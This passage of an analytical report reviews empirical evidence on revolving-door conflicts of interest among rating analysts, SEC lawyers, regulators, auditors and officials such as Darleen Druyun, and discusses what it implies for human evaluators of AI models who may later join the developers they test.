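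Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs, but found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies. The inflated ratings also became less informative when checked against market measures of each company's credit. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between companies.

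Comparing an analyst's rating with another agency's rating of the same company is a good way to test whether analysts simply join companies that deserve high ratings. It is less effective at ruling out honest disagreement, because an analyst who sincerely thinks better of a company than her counterpart at the other agency does may be more likely to apply there.

Kempf's study, which she summarised for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, covers 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's. They rated 24,406 securities issued between 2000 and 2009, each backed by a pool of loans or other assets. Investment banks assembled and sold these securities. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank whose securities Moody's rated. About half of them, or 13% of all the analysts, joined a bank whose securities they had personally rated.

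A separate team at Moody's reviewed the ratings later and corrected them where necessary. Kempf treated analysts as accurate if their ratings needed little correction, and compared them with colleagues rating the same type of product at the same time. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to be hired by one of the banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' losses, which Moody's reviewers could not influence.

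That finding alone doesn't show that the hope of a bank job improved anyone's work, because banks may just have picked the analysts who were already good. Kempf therefore looked at how the same analyst's work changed when the analyst's chances of moving changed for reasons unrelated to talent. One reason was a sudden change in how many people the banks wanted to hire. Another was the departure of analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other types of securities, which could make it easier for the analyst to move too, perhaps because she now knew someone at a bank.

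With both methods, an analyst's accuracy improved by about 40% when her chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation. This is among the best evidence for the skill-signalling hypothesis, because it compares each analyst with herself. But it depends on a colleague's departure affecting the analyst only through her job prospects. If the departure also made her worry about her future at Moody's, for example, she might have worked harder for that reason.

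Kempf found favouritism in the same data. Analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank, while general optimism did not improve an analyst's chances of moving to a bank. ProMarket, reporting on an earlier draft, said that analysts who moved were on average no worse at rating their future employer's securities, but got worse at it in their last year at Moody's.

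Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, studied stock analysts who joined a company they had been covering. In their last year before the move, they biased their earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations in ways that suggested they were seeking favour. Similarly, Cohen (1986), as described by Lucca and colleagues, found that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year of service.

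Leniency that appears only in a person's final year is hard to explain by long-standing admiration, which should have affected earlier decisions too. Her opinion may still have changed before she decided to move. The pattern also suggests that studies that average decisions over a whole career may miss a short period of leniency at the end.

People may also favour companies in which their future employer has invested. Biwen Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, studied analysts who left firms that publish investment research for firms that invest. In the year before moving, they wrote more favourably about companies in which their future employer had large holdings, according to IR Impact's *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition* (2021). The effect involved companies where one analyst's opinion could matter more, such as small ones that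 few others covered. An AI evaluator who hoped to join an investment fund could similarly favour a developer in which the fund held shares. This bias would not appear in a study limited to her reports on her next employer, because she would never have tested the fund.

### Government lawyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law, employs lawyers who sue companies over false financial accounts. Many of them later join private law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 such cases between 1990 and 2007. When the data ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

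deHaan and colleagues judged how tough a lawyer had been by the size of the financial penalty, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They didn't count wins, because 93% of the cases settled, and a quick settlement can reflect either weakness or strength.

Lawyers who later joined law firms mostly did not differ from the others, although penalties in their cases tended to be larger when there were any. Lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC differed more clearly, and had been tougher. When the firm was at the 75th percentile for this work rather than the middle of the range, penalties were 28% larger, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely, though this last result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

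This pattern fits skill-signalling, since a firm that defends clients against the SEC benefits most from hiring someone who knows how the SEC builds a case. But it could also mean that such firms hire the best lawyers, who would have been tough anyway. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving. They also point out that if talent explained everything, all the lawyers who left for good jobs should have been tougher, but only those who joined the specialist firms were. That argument is reasonable, but Kempf's comparison of the same person under different job prospects is stronger evidence.

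DeHaan and colleagues also found a few signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based at the SEC's Washington headquarters were less likely to have cases with criminal proceedings. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive. When the researchers compared these lawyers' final-year cases with their earlier ones, they found no difference, but only 15 lawyers had cases from both periods.

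No lawyer in these data joined a law firm they had opposed in a case, so the study can't show whether lawyers are lenient toward a specific future employer, which is what the patent study measured. It shows only whether those who left for law firms were more lenient in general, and on average they weren't.

The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue. A lawyer who wanted to please a defence firm might do more for it by letting an investigation lapse, and the SEC doesn't publish the cases it drops. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point to The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. To try to get around the problem, deHaan and colleagues looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC had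 little choice but to sue. Any favours in those cases would have had to take the form of milder charges, and they found no sign of that.

Other scholars are cautious about the result. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, called the study creative but judged its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive. Hayes's verdict seems too harsh if the claim is only that lawyers who moved were no softer once a case had begun, but it is fair if the claim is that the revolving door does no harm at the SEC.

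### Bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues studied 34,064 online CVs, with duplicates removed, of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared moves between regulators and private employers with how often each regulator took severe action against banks in a given state and year, such as ordering a bank to stop unsafe practices or withdrawing its deposit insurance.

Lucca and colleagues found that when enforcement was strict, slightly more regulators left for the private sector and many more people joined the regulators. They reasoned that fewer would leave at such times if regulators earned their next job through leniency. Based on both findings, they suggest that people enter regulation to learn its complexities.

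The study doesn't record what individual regulators decided. Strict enforcement might create compliance jobs at banks, which might fill them with the most lenient regulators they could find. Departures would then rise during strict periods even though banks were rewarding leniency. Lucca and colleagues accept that they can't rule out distortions in individual decisions and call their evidence "admittedly naïve".

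Their data are more useful for showing who stays in oversight. Regulators with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than those without one. The median stay was six years. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. This fits Bond and Glode's model, in which industry draws away the most capable overseers. But a degree is a crude measure of ability, and the CVs come only from people who chose to post them.

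Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, followed the whole careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business were associated with more regulation and stricter enforcement. Again, this compares types of people, so it doesn't show how an official treated the company she later joined.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. The patent study and *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* measure how people treat a specific future employer. The SEC and bank studies measure whether people who leave, or agencies that lose staff, are lenient in general. A person can be strict with almost every firm and still be lenient with the one she wants to join.

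Suppose, with invented figures, that two analysts each rate 100 securities, including 10 from a bank that one of them will later join. The analyst who stays gets 20 ratings wrong, including two of the bank's. The one who leaves works harder to build a reputation and gets only nine of her other 90 ratings wrong. However, she gets four of the bank's 10 wrong, always in its favour. With 13 mistakes in total, she is more accurate overall than the analyst who stays, but she makes twice as many mistakes about her future employer.

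The patent study found the same combination in real data. Examiners who later left granted patents that received about 6–9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. The departing examiners' patents were of lower quality only when granted to future or likely employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the difference between examiners, but it resembles what Kempf found at Moody's.

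Whether the arrangement benefits the public therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. In the invented example, investors as a group gain from the mover's work, but those who buy the future employer's securities lose. If a mistake about that bank does five times as much damage as any other, the mover's 13 mistakes do as much damage as 29 ordinary ones and her colleague's 20 do as much as 28, so the benefit disappears. This matters in AI safety, where missing a single flaw in a very capable model could do more harm than many small errors elsewhere.

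The effect of future jobs on decisions also depends on the kind of work. A patent examiner can help a law firm every week by approving its applications, and the firm can see who approved them. An SEC lawyer faces a defence firm in one or two cases, often as part of a team, so he has fewer chances to do it a favour, and joining that firm afterwards would look bad. He can do more for his career by showing every firm in the market that he would be a difficult opponent.

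### What carries over to AI evaluation

An AI evaluator's position resembles a patent examiner's. Her work requires a lot of judgement, her manager may not have time to repeat it, the developer knows who she is, and she may be able to earn much more in industry. The patent study suggests that these conditions can produce leniency even without a job offer. The final-year results suggest that the risk is highest when she has begun to think seriously about leaving.

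The size of the effect among patent examiners doesn't apply to AI evaluators. Almost any patent application can succeed if the applicant narrows it enough, so approving an extra one was rarely a dramatic step for an examiner. Hiding a serious hazard is a much bigger step, and an evaluator may refuse to do it for any salary. She might be as lenient as the patent examiners about small matters, though, such as whether to describe a weakness as "limited".

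Employers may also differ. Patent examiners mostly join law firms, which make money when their clients' applications succeed. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer's product team is more like these examiners, while one who hopes to join its safety team is more like the SEC lawyers who went to specialist firms.

It would be hard to run a similar study in AI, because researchers would have far less to compare.

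| Field | Decisions studied | Comparison available | Later check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Over one million | Near-random assignment to examiners | Citations by later patents |
| Credit ratings | 24,406 in Kempf's study | Colleagues' ratings, or another agency's rating of the same company | Later corrections and investors' losses |
| SEC lawsuits | 284 cases | Other lawyers' cases | No clear measure, since most cases settle |
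| AI evaluation | Few, and tests vary between models | A second team, if the developer admits one | Incidents, if a flaw surfaces |

By a rough calculation, a study of final verdicts could take decades to detect whether the hope of a job influences evaluators. If evaluators normally give a favourable verdict 65% of the time, and the hope of a job raises this by 8.5 percentage points, the lower estimate in the patent study, a researcher would need about 460 verdicts on prospective employers and 460 on other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The number would be higher if the same few evaluators wrote many of the reports. Leading developers together release perhaps a few dozen major models a year.

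Evaluators also make many smaller decisions before the final verdict. A single evaluation can include thousands of test runs, and someone has to judge whether many of them count as dangerous. Researchers could randomly assign the same transcripts to several evaluators, sometimes hiding which company made the model. If an evaluator scored a prospective employer's transcripts more leniently when she knew the company's name, admiration for its work could not fully explain the difference, because the transcripts would be identical. This comparison would miss any effect on how hard she searched, so the researchers would also need records of how many attempts she made and which leads she dropped.

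The way staff are assigned is another obstacle, because evaluation bodies usually have good reason to send their cybersecurity specialist to the cybersecurity test, whichever company built the model. If the specialist also hopes to work for that company, a researcher can't easily separate the effect of her hopes on her findings from the effect of her expertise. An evaluation body with several qualified people could choose between them at random, but in a small field it will often have only one. It could still ask a second person to repeat part of the work, which would give researchers the kind of comparison that Cornaggia and colleagues got from other agencies' ratings.

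Teams also write many AI reports. If one of five authors later joins the developer, outsiders can't tell which sentences she wrote or whether her colleagues had already corrected a bias. This problem doesn't arise in the patent data, because one examiner is responsible for each decision. An evaluation body could avoid it by keeping a private record of who ran each test and who wrote each judgement.

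Tabakovic and Wollmann's method of identifying likely employers would work badly in AI. Many developers have offices in the same few cities, so an evaluator's move to San Francisco would not show which of several rivals she had considered. Kempf's use of colleagues' departures is more promising. If two people joined an evaluation body together and one leaves for a developer, the other's chances of following may rise. Researchers could then check whether her reports on that developer change. A confidential survey that asked evaluators, before they began a test, where they hoped to work would be more direct, if they answered honestly.

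The most serious gap is the lack of clear evidence about later outcomes. Rating analysts eventually learn whether borrowers repaid, but an AI model that never causes an incident may have been safe, may have avoided one by chance, or may have been repaired after the developer read the private report. Developers also replace models quickly, sometimes before outsiders have had time to find a flaw. An evaluation body could check earlier evaluations by having a fresh team re-test a sample of older models, with more time and better tools than the first evaluator had. If the team found that evaluators had missed more flaws in the models of companies they later joined, that would be much more informative than a list of the evaluators' later employers.

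## Experiments and changes in employment rules

Career records can't fully separate people who became lenient because they wanted a job from people who were already lenient. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning conflicts of interest at random. Experiments on forensic experts, valuations and pollution audits have all found that conflicts change people's judgements, but none offered anyone a future job. Studies of changes in employment law address future jobs more directly. The largest study of such a law found that some senior American officials give up pay to protect their chances of a later job. The evidence that restrictions make officials stricter is weaker, and some restrictions seem to deter people from public office.

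### Experiments on conflicts of interest

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. If the two experts disagree, each lawyer may have picked an expert who already favoured their side. To rule this out, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders using two standard risk-assessment tools. They misled some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the same four case files, according to Big Think.

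Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap varied, and the largest was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

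The experts didn't recognise the bias in themselves. The researchers later sent participants the scores so they could see how they compared, but this didn't change their minds, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist at the University of South Florida, told the magazine that people in his field accept that bias exists but say "it's not a problem for me".

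Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They compared participants' public statements with their private judgements, which participants had a clear incentive to make objectively. Working with someone who had a stake in the answer biased both. Moore and his co-authors concluded that people believed their biased assessments, because their private judgements should have been accurate if they had only been saying what their partner wanted to hear.

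An AI evaluator who softens a report may therefore be sincere when she declares it impartial. In the earlier worked example, she weighed a $60,000 gain against a $50,000 loss. Someone who believes her own report never makes that calculation, so a larger penalty for misleading readers may not affect her. Comparing her private report with the public one could also miss the bias, because both might contain it.

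The third experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a system that changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

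The audit reform is stronger evidence for policy than a laboratory study, because real auditors changed their reports and real plants responded. But the reform changed several things at once, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the effect came from removing the plant's control over the auditor's fee and how much came from checking the auditor's work. If a neutral fund paid an AI evaluator, she would no longer depend on the developer for her current fee, but she could still hope that the developer would hire her later. Checks on her accuracy would discourage leniency whether it came from the fee or from the hope of a job.

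The forensic experiment tests allegiance to the side that hired the expert, the valuation experiment tests affiliation with an interested party, and the Gujarat experiment tests payment and oversight. Experiments that directly test the effect of an expected job seem to be very rare, if any exist. One could ask participants to grade work from several invented companies, and tell half of them that one company will later choose some graders for a better-paid task. The experimenter could also vary whether that company has previously chosen generous graders or accurate ones. Under the capture hypothesis, participants would favour the company when it rewards generosity. Under the skill-signalling hypothesis, they would grade more accurately when it rewards accuracy.

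The existing experiments can't show how large either effect would be. A future job is less certain than a fee that someone has already agreed to pay, so it might influence an evaluator less. But the job could also be worth hundreds of times as much as the fee, which might increase its influence.

### Giving up pay to protect a future job

American federal officials whose basic salary reaches a set level ($172,400 in 2021) face extra restrictions for one year after they leave. They may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to influence a decision, or represent or advise foreign entities. They can still take a job at a company the agency regulates and advise it without contacting the agency. An official who hopes to lobby her old agency therefore has a reason to keep her salary just below the threshold.

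Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, searched about 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 for people who did this. The records are annual, so someone who worked throughout the period appears 18 times.

For each agency, they plotted how many people earned each salary, then fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the plot away from the threshold to estimate what the pattern would be without it. If people are avoiding the restriction, more of them than the curve predicts should earn just below the threshold and fewer just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve predicts 100 people earning up to $6,000 above the threshold, but the agency has only 50, and has 50 more than predicted just below it. Half of the people who would have earned slightly more than the threshold have kept their pay down, and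 the width of the gap suggests that they will give up as much as $6,000 a year to avoid the restriction.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found statistically significant bunching below the threshold in 33 of the 166 agencies they tested, including the SEC and several bank regulators. In these 33 agencies, about 49% of staff responded to the threshold, and an employee who was only just willing to stay below it gave up $6,388 a year.

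The 49% describes only people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take it as a sign that nearly half of all staff in these agencies are considering private-sector jobs, but junior staff with much lower salaries may think differently. Of the staff in these agencies whom they could follow by name, only 4.3% ever earned a salary in the $5,000 range just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also describe the lost pay as 7.4% of salary, but they use the average salary. The lost pay was only 3.7% of the 2021 threshold, which is closer to what the people who lost it earned.

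The researchers' model explains how much pay a person should be willing to give up:

share of pay given up = (λ × θ × τ) ÷ (r − μ).

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is how attractive outside pay is compared with government pay, and τ is the share of later earnings that the restriction would cost. The denominator converts a yearly amount into a lifetime one, where r is the rate at which the person discounts future money and μ is the rate at which pay grows. Suppose an official has a 5% chance of an offer each year, values the outside job at 1.2 times her present pay and would lose 4% of her later earnings to the restriction. If r is six percentage points higher than μ, the formula predicts that she would give up 4% of her salary, or about $6,900 at the 2021 threshold. These inputs are invented, but they show that a modest chance of leaving can explain sacrifices of the size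 found in the data.

The strongest check comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the restriction until April 2014 and showed bunching only after the exemption ended. When the analysis was repeated with a false threshold $20,000 below the real one, bunching appeared in just two agencies. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed 25 agencies to write new financial rules, employees of those agencies became 6–10% more likely to earn just below the real threshold. The agencies' new powers probably made their employees' experience more valuable to industry.

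The people who stayed just below the threshold had received nearly 30% more promotions and about 22% larger bonuses than other well-paid colleagues, but their promotions and raises slowed as they approached the threshold. Those who left the government were more than twice as likely as the average departing employee to become lobbyists.

This evidence doesn't depend on where officials later worked. They changed their behaviour while still in government, when many had probably not yet received a job offer. But the change was in their own pay, which costs the public nothing. To show that they also treated industry more leniently, researchers need evidence about the officials' decisions.

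### Effects on decisions

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used the same change at the SEC to study enforcement. From 2014, only lawyers above the threshold would face the restriction when they left. If the hope of an outside job had made lawyers lenient, those above the threshold should have become stricter, because outside jobs were now worth less to them. If lawyers had instead been using tough cases to show their skill, those above the threshold should have become less strict.

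The researchers compared SEC enforcement lawyers who earned within $5,000 of the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the change, lawyers just above and just below the threshold did not differ significantly. Afterwards, those above it did more enforcement work. They were more likely to lead a case, to ask a court to freeze a defendant's assets and to allege fraud, and more of their cases were contested rather than settled.

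This fits the capture hypothesis, but lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. The share of the sample just below it rose from 64% before the change to 94% afterwards. The few who stayed above it may have had no interest in leaving, or may have cared most about enforcement, so they might have been equally strict without the new restriction. The sample contained 1,502 yearly records of individual lawyers, and these percentages imply that only about 60 records were for lawyers above the threshold after the change.

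The membership of the group below the threshold changed too. If lawyers who hoped to leave moved into that group, its average strictness could have fallen without anyone changing how they worked. A better test would classify lawyers by what they earned in 2012, before the SEC asked to end its exemption, and follow both groups regardless of later changes in pay. If the lawyers who had been above the threshold became stricter, changes in membership couldn't explain it.

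The result seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding that SEC lawyers who later joined specialist defence firms had been tougher than their colleagues. Both could be right, because the restriction stops a former lawyer from contacting the SEC for a year but still lets her use her knowledge of how it builds a case. This reduces the value of her contacts more than the value of her skill, so it could weaken her reason to stay on good terms with companies while leaving her reason to prove her ability mostly intact. An AI cooling-off rule could similarly let an evaluator join a developer's safety team but bar her from representing the developer in negotiations with her former employer.

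Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that the 33 agencies with bunching had about 15% fewer rules requiring companies to file paperwork, or roughly nine fewer than the average agency's 60. Companies spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with these agencies' rules.

This comparison is much weaker than the one at the SEC, because the agencies do very different work. The group without bunching includes the Social Security Administration, which needs forms from a large part of the population. Agencies with bunching were also more independent of the White House, and organisations spent more on lobbying them. Any of these differences could affect how many rules they write. Fewer forms also don't necessarily mean weaker oversight, because an agency might replace a long questionnaire with an inspection.

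The estimates also changed considerably within six months. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises the results Kalmenovitz presented that April, and every main figure is different in the October working paper.

| Estimate | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agencies with significant bunching | 13 | 33 |
| Share of staff who respond | 32% | 49% |
| Yearly pay given up | $4,000 | $6,388 |
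| Fewer rules than in other agencies | 51% | 15% |

Both versions found bunching, and the SEC's exemption makes that bunching hard to explain as an accident of the pay scale. The size of the response is less certain, and the difference in rules shrank by more than two thirds.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses data from 1960 to 1996 to study how much US state commissions let utilities charge for electricity, a decision that is easier to measure. States began restricting officials' later jobs at different times, so Law and Long could compare states that had just introduced such a law with those that hadn't. The laws covered large groups of public employees and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, which makes it less likely that states passed them because of electricity prices.

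They found no effect on prices for homes or commercial customers. Prices for industrial customers were 5–9% lower in the first four years after a law passed, but the difference then disappeared. The estimated average effect over all the years after a law passed was not significant for any type of customer.

Even the temporary fall may be smaller than it appears. By the same estimates, industrial prices in these states were already about 4% lower in the year before the laws passed, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. Measured from that year, the further fall was less than 1% in the first year and about 5% in the fourth, and it had disappeared by the fifth.

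Law and Long suggest two reasons why the benefit didn't last. Utilities have small profit margins, so regulators eventually have to let them pass on higher costs. Utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as lobbying or campaign contributions. Only industrial customers benefited, and Law and Long suggest this may be because these customers could still hire former commissioners. If so, the laws partly replaced one group of prospective employers with another. A rule that barred AI evaluators only from joining the developers they test could have a similar effect, because evaluators could still join a rival or an investor with a stake in the result.

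A restriction on company auditors is a closer professional parallel to AI evaluation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a listed American company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The effect of this cooling-off rule is hard to isolate because the same Act also created a body to inspect audit firms, limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and required lead audit partners to rotate. A study would need to compare auditors who were likely to join a client with colleagues who weren't, since inspections and partner rotation applied to both.

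### Effects on recruitment and retention

Restrictions on later jobs can also change who does the work. Law and Long examined the careers of 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Commissioners from states that barred them from later working on cases they had handled in office had served about 3.2 years less than the others, against an average of 6.6 years. They were also about 40 percentage points less likely to work in the private sector afterwards. In a related study, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise.

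The lower expertise could mean that the laws discouraged able people from applying. It could also reflect other differences between the states, because the results compare commissioners across states rather than the same commission before and after a law. Law and Long advise caution because the sample is small.

The shorter terms may have another explanation. If a commissioner can't later work on any case she handled, each new case removes some of her future job options, which gives her a reason to leave early. An evaluation body could create the same incentive by barring staff from joining any developer they had ever tested. An evaluator might leave after one year because after three she might have no major developer left to join. A bar that expired a year after each evaluation would avoid this problem, although she could still time her departure around it.

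Evidence from politics is more convincing, because it follows states as their laws changed. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studies laws that restrict former state legislators from representing private interests before government, usually by imposing a cooling-off period. By March 2025, 39 states had such laws, according to the Cato Institute.

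After a state introduced one of these laws, fewer new candidates ran for its legislature. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues reported that the fall was largest among independents and moderates, and that more elections went uncontested. Some people apparently see a legislative seat partly as a route to a lobbying career, and are less willing to run when that route is harder.

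The study measures a drawback that Bond and Glode's model predicted. Running for office differs from applying to test AI models, and a candidate who loses interest in politics may have many other careers available. But an AI evaluation body that imposed a long cooling-off period could still lose the applicants who see it as a few years' training before a job at a developer. The effect on its work would depend on how good those applicants were and who replaced them.

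Kalmenovitz and colleagues predicted a much smaller effect on recruitment. In their model, a two-year restriction for federal officials would reduce the number of people willing to work in these agencies by 0.13%, and abolishing the restriction would increase the number by about 0.2%. These figures come from simulations rather than observed changes in applications, and they depend on an assumption about how strongly people respond to expected lifetime pay. They also don't reflect differences in staff ability.

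The simulated effect is also small because federal staff can avoid the restriction by staying below the salary threshold. State legislators don't have this option because their rule covers all of them, whatever their pay. The federal estimate is therefore weak evidence of how a cooling-off period would affect an AI evaluation body if it applied to everyone there.

### Avoidance, timing and checks

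Some restrictions on later employment mainly change who moves. A 2007 US law bars congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year if they become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* used records of congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that some staff kept their pay below the threshold after the law took effect. According to PoliSciData, these staff were more likely to become lobbyists and brought in more revenue at the start of their lobbying careers.

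Cain and Drutman (2014) also studied the 2007 law. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, they found that a smaller share of the staff covered by the law became lobbyists, but demand for staff who weren't covered rose. Lobbying firms still wanted people who knew Congress, and could hire them from slightly lower positions. Similarly, a cooling-off period that applied only to an AI evaluation body's lead evaluators might make their deputies, who may have run most of the tests, more attractive to developers.

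A rule is harder to avoid if it depends on something that staff can't easily change. Salary and job title are poor choices because managers and employees can agree to change them. A rule based on which developers' models an evaluator has tested would be better. An evaluator could still avoid it by declining to test models from the developer she hoped to join, but that would remove the conflict of interest as long as the evaluation body had someone else who could do the test.

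Longer restrictions may have little effect even when people obey them. Strickland (2020), also described by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, found that longer cooling-off periods did not significantly reduce the rate at which state legislators became lobbyists. Legislators who wait and then take the same jobs still have much the same reason to please future employers. Their contacts may be worth less by then, but that weakens the incentive only if employers wanted them for their contacts.

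The simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues also supports this. Doubling the federal restriction from one year to two reduced leniency by only 0.5%. In the model, an official who leaves after 15 years has another 27 years of work ahead of her, so losing one year costs less than 4% of her later earnings. In the earlier worked example, a one-year bar had a much larger effect because the job at the developer was expected to last only four years. A bar would therefore matter most to an AI evaluator who expected very high pay for a short time, such as someone hoping to join a company shortly before its shares became much more valuable.

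The researchers also simulated stronger checks inside an agency. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency reduced leniency by 50.2% and the number of people willing to work at the agency by 4.1%. They conclude that stronger checks may work better than longer restrictions, since officials can avoid a salary threshold but not an internal review.

That may well be true, but the simulation is poor evidence for it. In the model, each extra bit of leniency adds roughly the same amount to an official's later pay, while the expected penalty rises with the square of her leniency. She becomes more lenient until the next step would add more to the expected penalty than to her later pay. Under these assumptions, doubling the penalty always cuts leniency by about half, regardless of the payroll data. The model also assumes that leniency raises later pay, which is the main point in dispute between the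 capture and skill-signalling hypotheses.

The Gujarat experiment provides better support for checks, because it measured what auditors reported under a new system. But rewarding good work more heavily can harm the organisation. According to ProMarket, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz found that performance pay made regulators work harder but also led the more productive ones to leave for the private sector. If an AI evaluation body scored its staff on accuracy and published the results, staff would have a reason to be rigorous, but developers would also see whom to hire. Keeping the scores private would make the best evaluators harder to identify, but it would also weaken their incentive to impress future employers with accurate work.

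## Documented job moves from government and evaluation bodies

Employment records can show that officials tend to favour the firms they later join, but not whether a particular official did. To establish that, an investigator has to find out when the job talks began, what the official decided during them, and whether the decision would otherwise have been different. In two American cases, investigators found emails that dated the job talks, but they proved favouritism only in the second, because the official confessed. In AI, the letters about Matt Clifford's move from a UK research agency to Anthropic show a conflict of interest, but not a biased decision.

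### An inspector negotiating a job

The US Minerals Management Service used to inspect oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2008, one of its inspectors discussed a job with the Island Operating Company, a contractor that helped platform owners comply with federal rules. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010) presents the findings of the Interior Department inspector general's investigation.

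While looking into an anonymous complaint about gifts from oil companies, investigators found an inspector's emails about a job with a contractor. On 12 June 2008, an employee of the contractor told him the company would like to hire him for its compliance department. Four days later, he asked whether it would pay him $65,000 a year. He resigned on 8 August to take the job. Under federal ethics rules, these emails counted as seeking employment, so he needed a written waiver before doing any work that affected the contractor's finances. After the talks began, he inspected four platforms that the contractor operated.

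The investigators compared these four inspections with his earlier ones. Between October 2007 and May 2008, he had inspected the contractor's platforms 47 times and recorded 16 violations. In the four inspections after 12 June, he recorded none.

This comparison follows one person inspecting one company, so it allows for how strict he usually was. He had worked for the contractor before he joined the government, but any remaining loyalty should have affected the first 47 inspections too. But four inspections are too few to prove that he became lenient. If each of the 16 violations came from a different inspection, an inspector as strict as before would have had a 19% chance of finding nothing in four visits. The chance would be higher if he had found several violations on the same visit. A second inspector could have settled the question by visiting the same four platforms soon afterwards.

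In October 2009, federal prosecutors declined to take the case, and the inspector general referred it to the head of the agency. By then the inspector had been gone for more than a year, so the agency probably had little power to discipline him. Kendall's covering memo states that all the misconduct took place before 2007, but the emails and the four inspections date from 2008.

Inspectors in that office may have been lenient because of existing ties to the industry as well as the job talks. The office's manager told investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with industry staff since childhood. In a 2006 email, a former inspector wrote that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". A ban on taking industry jobs would not have changed those friendships.

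### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

Darleen Druyun was a senior official who oversaw the US Air Force's purchases of aircraft and other equipment. In 2002, she was supervising negotiations to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing for about $20 billion while planning to retire and look for work in the defence industry. When Michael Sears, Boeing's former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to helping her break the law, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia (2004) published a detailed account of what had happened.

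| Date in 2002 | Job talks | Air Force work |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Considering a job at Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor | Recuses herself from Lockheed matters |
| 5 September | Her daughter, a Boeing employee, tells Sears what job she wants | Still handling the tanker lease |
| 16 October | Verbally accepts a job at Lockheed | Still handling the tanker lease |
| 17 October | Discusses a Boeing job, salary and bonus with Sears at Orlando airport | Discusses a fighter-jet contract with him at the same meeting |
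| 22 October | No decision yet on Boeing's offer | Attends a Pentagon meeting on a fair price for Boeing's tankers |
| 5 November | Meets Sears again about the job | Recuses herself from Boeing matters |
| 15 November | Has received two formal offers from Boeing | Retires |
| 16 December | Accepts a job at Boeing | None |

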